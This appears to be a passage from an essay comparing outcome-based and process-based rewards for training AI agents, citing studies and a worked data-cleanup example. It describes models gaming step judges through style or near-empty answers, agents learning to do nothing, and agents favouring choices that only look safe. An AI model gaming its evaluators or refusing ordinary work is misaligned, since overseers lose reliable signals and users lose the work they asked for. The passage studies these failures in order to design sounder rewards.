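Tiwari and colleagues also reworded solutions scored by the first judge without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model's solutions had averaged 0.246, so 43 percent of the gain from training came from style. The problems were probably too hard for so small a model to gain much by solving them correctly. If a judge penalizes risky steps, a cleanup agent that can't find a good solution could similarly raise its score by deleting nothing.

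Some researchers therefore combine the two signals. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, keep correct answers with well-supported steps and incorrect answers with poorly supported ones, and leave out at least some of the cases where the two signals disagree. They report better answers and better reasoning. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to judge steps without step labels. The model marks each step of a solution, predicts whether the final answer is right, and earns a reward only if the prediction is correct. It learns to mark steps accurately because accurate marks help it predict. The method suits mathematics, but where results depend on chance, a lucky shortcut would count as a success and the model would learn to approve it.

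### Scoring the risk before the result is known

A reviewer can instead score the risk the agent took. The reviewer reads the log up to the moment of choice, estimates how likely each result was and how bad it would be, and writes down the expected score. The reviewer learns what happened only after recording this score, so hindsight bias can't affect it. This follows Kim and Sandholm's rule that evaluators must fix their estimates before they see the results.

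The estimate often doesn't have to be precise. The shortcut is the better choice only if its risk of destroying data is below 0.08 percent, and its actual risk is 2 percent. A reviewer could underestimate that risk by a factor of 20 and still rank the two routes correctly, while someone who watched eight runs of each would usually see no data loss. If the actual risk were 0.2 percent, the shortcut would still be the worse choice, but a reviewer who underestimated the risk by a factor of three would prefer the shortcut.

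If agents can be tested in a sandbox, the reviewer can measure part of the risk instead of guessing it. The reviewer saves the state of the environment just before the agent's choice, restarts it from there many times, and records how often data is lost. This takes more resources than asking for one opinion, and it works only if the sandbox contains the same dangers as the original environment.

Overestimating risk causes harm too. Suppose a nervous reviewer gives the careful route a 1 percent chance of destroying data. Its expected score becomes 0.90 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.10, which is below the 0 an agent gets for doing nothing. An agent trained on such scores would learn to stop working. Training also rewards the agent for choices that look safe to the reviewer, whether or not they are, and this same pressure caused Tiwari and colleagues' step judges to fail.

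A reviewer who has read about a bug in the delete command should still score the choice on the risk the agent could have foreseen. A reviewer who knows too little, however, needs the result as evidence. One remedy is to show the reviewer the result after they record a score, and to keep the original score next to any revised one so that others can judge whether the revision rests on new evidence or on hindsight.

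### What results do better

An evaluator who can verify the result directly is hard to fool. The model that wrote one empty sentence satisfied a judge that graded its steps, but it would have scored zero on any check of its answers.

Two overviews of reward methods seem to disagree about whether outcome rewards are easier to manipulate than process rewards. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to manipulation and describes step scores as noisier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists outcome reward models as easier to manipulate than process ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who checks the result. The survey gives outcome rewards its top rating because they rely on verified answers. A learned model that only guesses whether an answer is right can also be fooled, and it sees less of the work than a judge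 that scores every step. But verification protects only what the check covers, as the 41 incomplete fixes in Sahoo and colleagues' study show.

Checking results also helps correct evaluators that misjudge good steps. Palandye and colleagues' process reward gave no credit for a step that didn't match the reference solution, even if the step was sound in a different solution. A check of the final answer would accept both solutions. Sahoo and colleagues' program classed the 15 valid but unfamiliar solutions as "Lucky". They had passed the tests, and without that result there would have been less reason to look at them again.

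Sometimes the unfamiliar method is better. Suppose a cleanup agent takes a complete snapshot of the data store, runs the broad delete command, and then restores any needed files that are missing. A reviewer who knows that broad delete commands are dangerous might give this method the same −1.02 score as the shortcut. But if each run had a 2 percent risk of loss, there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one loss in 149 runs, so 149 runs without a loss would give the reviewer good reason to reconsider.

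Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, defend outcome rewards more generally. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the probability that unsound reasoning does. They show that group-relative training with large groups gives sound reasoning a positive average advantage, and unsound reasoning a negative one, whenever α is greater than β. If half of the attempts are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the average score is 0.6. Sound attempts then average 0.3 above the group and unsound ones 0.3 below, even though some unsound attempts are rewarded.

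Wen and colleagues' evidence comes from a 32-billion-parameter model. If a problem counts as solved when any of many attempts gets the right answer, a model not trained on outcomes can eventually catch up with one that was, partly by reaching right answers by chance. When they counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the outcome-trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. A language model judged the reasoning, with some checks by hand.

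*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer and whether a reader could reach the answer from the reasoning alone. Outcome rewards did not ensure either, but training on a small set of good examples beforehand improved both. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that outcome training finds the correct steps if they give a large enough advantage in reaching the correct answer. If the model before training is too weak to turn correct steps into correct answers often enough, training may settle on the wrong steps.

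### When each side is right

Wen and colleagues' condition is a useful test outside mathematics. In the cleanup, a score that records only whether the job finished gives α = 0.90 for the careful route and β = 0.98 for the shortcut. The condition fails, so more training on results makes the agent worse. If destroyed data scores −100, the averages are 0.90 for the careful route and −1.02 for the shortcut. Training then favors the careful route again, provided that the method doesn't rescale the loss away and there are enough runs to include some losses.

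Defenders of outcome scoring are therefore right about tasks where the score counts the harms that matter, good decisions score better on average, and repeated failure is acceptable. Much of mathematics and sandboxed coding comes close to meeting these conditions. Evaluators in these areas can also verify results more easily than they can judge steps, and a step judge may only add mistakes.

Scoring the decision is better than scoring the outcome when harm is rare, severe or irreversible, or when there will be only one run, because the evaluator can't wait for luck to average out. But the evaluator needs some way to tell a good step from a bad one, such as a rule, a sandbox or a reviewer who understands the work. If nobody can judge the steps or repeat the task, a single result is weak evidence, and the evaluator should leave the decision unscored.

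Results can show whether a reviewer estimates risk accurately. Suppose a reviewer has estimated a 2 percent risk of data loss for each of 1,000 decisions. If the estimates are right and the losses are independent, about 20 decisions will end in a loss, and the number will usually lie between 11 and 29. If 60 do, the reviewer is underestimating the risk and should raise later estimates. If none do, the reviewer has probably been overestimating the risk and scoring sound decisions too low. This check doesn't require blaming or excusing any agent for how its run happened to end.
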